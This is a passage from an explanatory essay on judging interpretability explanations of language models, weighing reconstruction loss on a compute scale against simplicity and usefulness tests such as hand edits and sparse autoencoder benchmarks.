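Even a replacement that passes every test might not be understood. A researcher could declare the whole network to be a single piece, which would make the replacement identical to the original. It would recover all of the compute and show no damage or divergence, but it would explain nothing. A useful score therefore needs to come with a measure of how simple the explanation is, such as the number of active pieces, and with evidence that people can interpret those pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their pieces tend to activate on coherent categories of text, but they call their account of the model's behaviour incomplete because they haven't yet explained how the pieces interact.

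The compute scale is still useful even if it doesn't measure understanding, because it corrects the inflated impression that percent recovered gives. This correction holds whether the missing nats come from gaps in understanding or from damage to the model.

A low score on the compute scale means that something is wrong with the replacement, though a small adapter might fix it. A high score removes one reason to doubt the replacement. Bushnaq and colleagues describe good reconstruction as "necessary (though not sufficient)" for a decomposition to have found the mechanisms the model uses.

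### Judging explanations by their use

Another approach is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it, such as construct inputs that make the model fail, tell which of two mechanisms produced an answer, or change one behaviour without affecting others. Loss would still be a convenient target while searching for explanations, just as developers train language models to lower their loss but judge them by what they can do. The bracket-counting circuit described earlier passed such a test when researchers used it to predict that the full model would fail on long lists. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues passed another when they edited one piece of it by hand and changed the model's emoticon predictions as intended.

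An autoencoder can improve on loss and still get worse at a useful task. Karvonen calls the loss gap a proxy for how useful an autoencoder is in practice, and his fine-tuning results show that the proxy is imperfect. Fine-tuning reduced the gap for both of the designs he tested. Autoencoders of one design also got substantially better at isolating named concepts in single dictionary items and at changing one attribute of a subject, such as a city's country, while leaving others alone. But they got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The compute scale would count all of the fine-tuned autoencoders as improvements because their loss gaps shrank.

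Tests of use have the opposite weakness, because each covers only one task and a researcher can choose tasks that suit the explanation. The emoticon edit shows that one piece does roughly what its discoverers thought, but it doesn't test the other 10,000. A loss measured on general text covers every behaviour needed to predict that text, including those nobody has thought to test.
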